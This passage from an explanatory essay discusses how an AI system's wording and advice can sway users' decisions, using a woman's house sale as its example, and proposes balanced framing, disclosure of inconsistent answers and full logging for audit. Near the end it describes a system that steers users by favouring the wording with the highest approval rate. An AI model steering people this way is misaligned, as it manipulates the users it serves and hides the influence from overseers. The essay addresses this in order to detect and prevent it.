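These averages compare the three groups that heard advice, so they show the effect of adding reasons more clearly than how far the AI moved people from their own views. Participants answered aloud, and some may have gone along with the advice without being convinced. Because each person judged every dilemma only once, the experiment can't show whether the advice mostly moved people who were already wavering. But the result is a good reason to treat a system's explanation as another influence on the answer, like the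 order of the story.

### Asking without steering

The woman should therefore give her own answer, if she has one, before the system offers an opinion. The system also needs to balance its wording. Choosing the opening sentence at random would stop it from learning to steer its users in general, but each user would still see only one version. For a decision as large as selling a house, the system should show her both versions together, with the same facts and about the same amount of detail in each. If she then hesitates, it shouldn't keep asking until she gives a clear answer.

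The system should also tell her what it has found. It could say, "You agreed to sell when I mentioned the operation first and refused when I mentioned the promise first." She might realize that one of those answers was a mistake, or that she can't choose between them. Either realization would help her more than being asked to confirm her latest answer. If the system has never asked her twice, it can say only that people's answers to such questions sometimes depend on the wording.

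Finally, the system should record the exact text of the question, the order of the options, any default and any advice it gave beforehand. If it recorded only "user approved the sale", the entry would be the same whichever version she saw. With the full record, she can check what led to her decision, and the system can remind her of it before asking whether she wants to cancel. An auditor could also compare many users' records. If approval rates differ sharply between wordings, and the system mostly uses the one with the highest rate, the auditor has good evidence that it is steering people.
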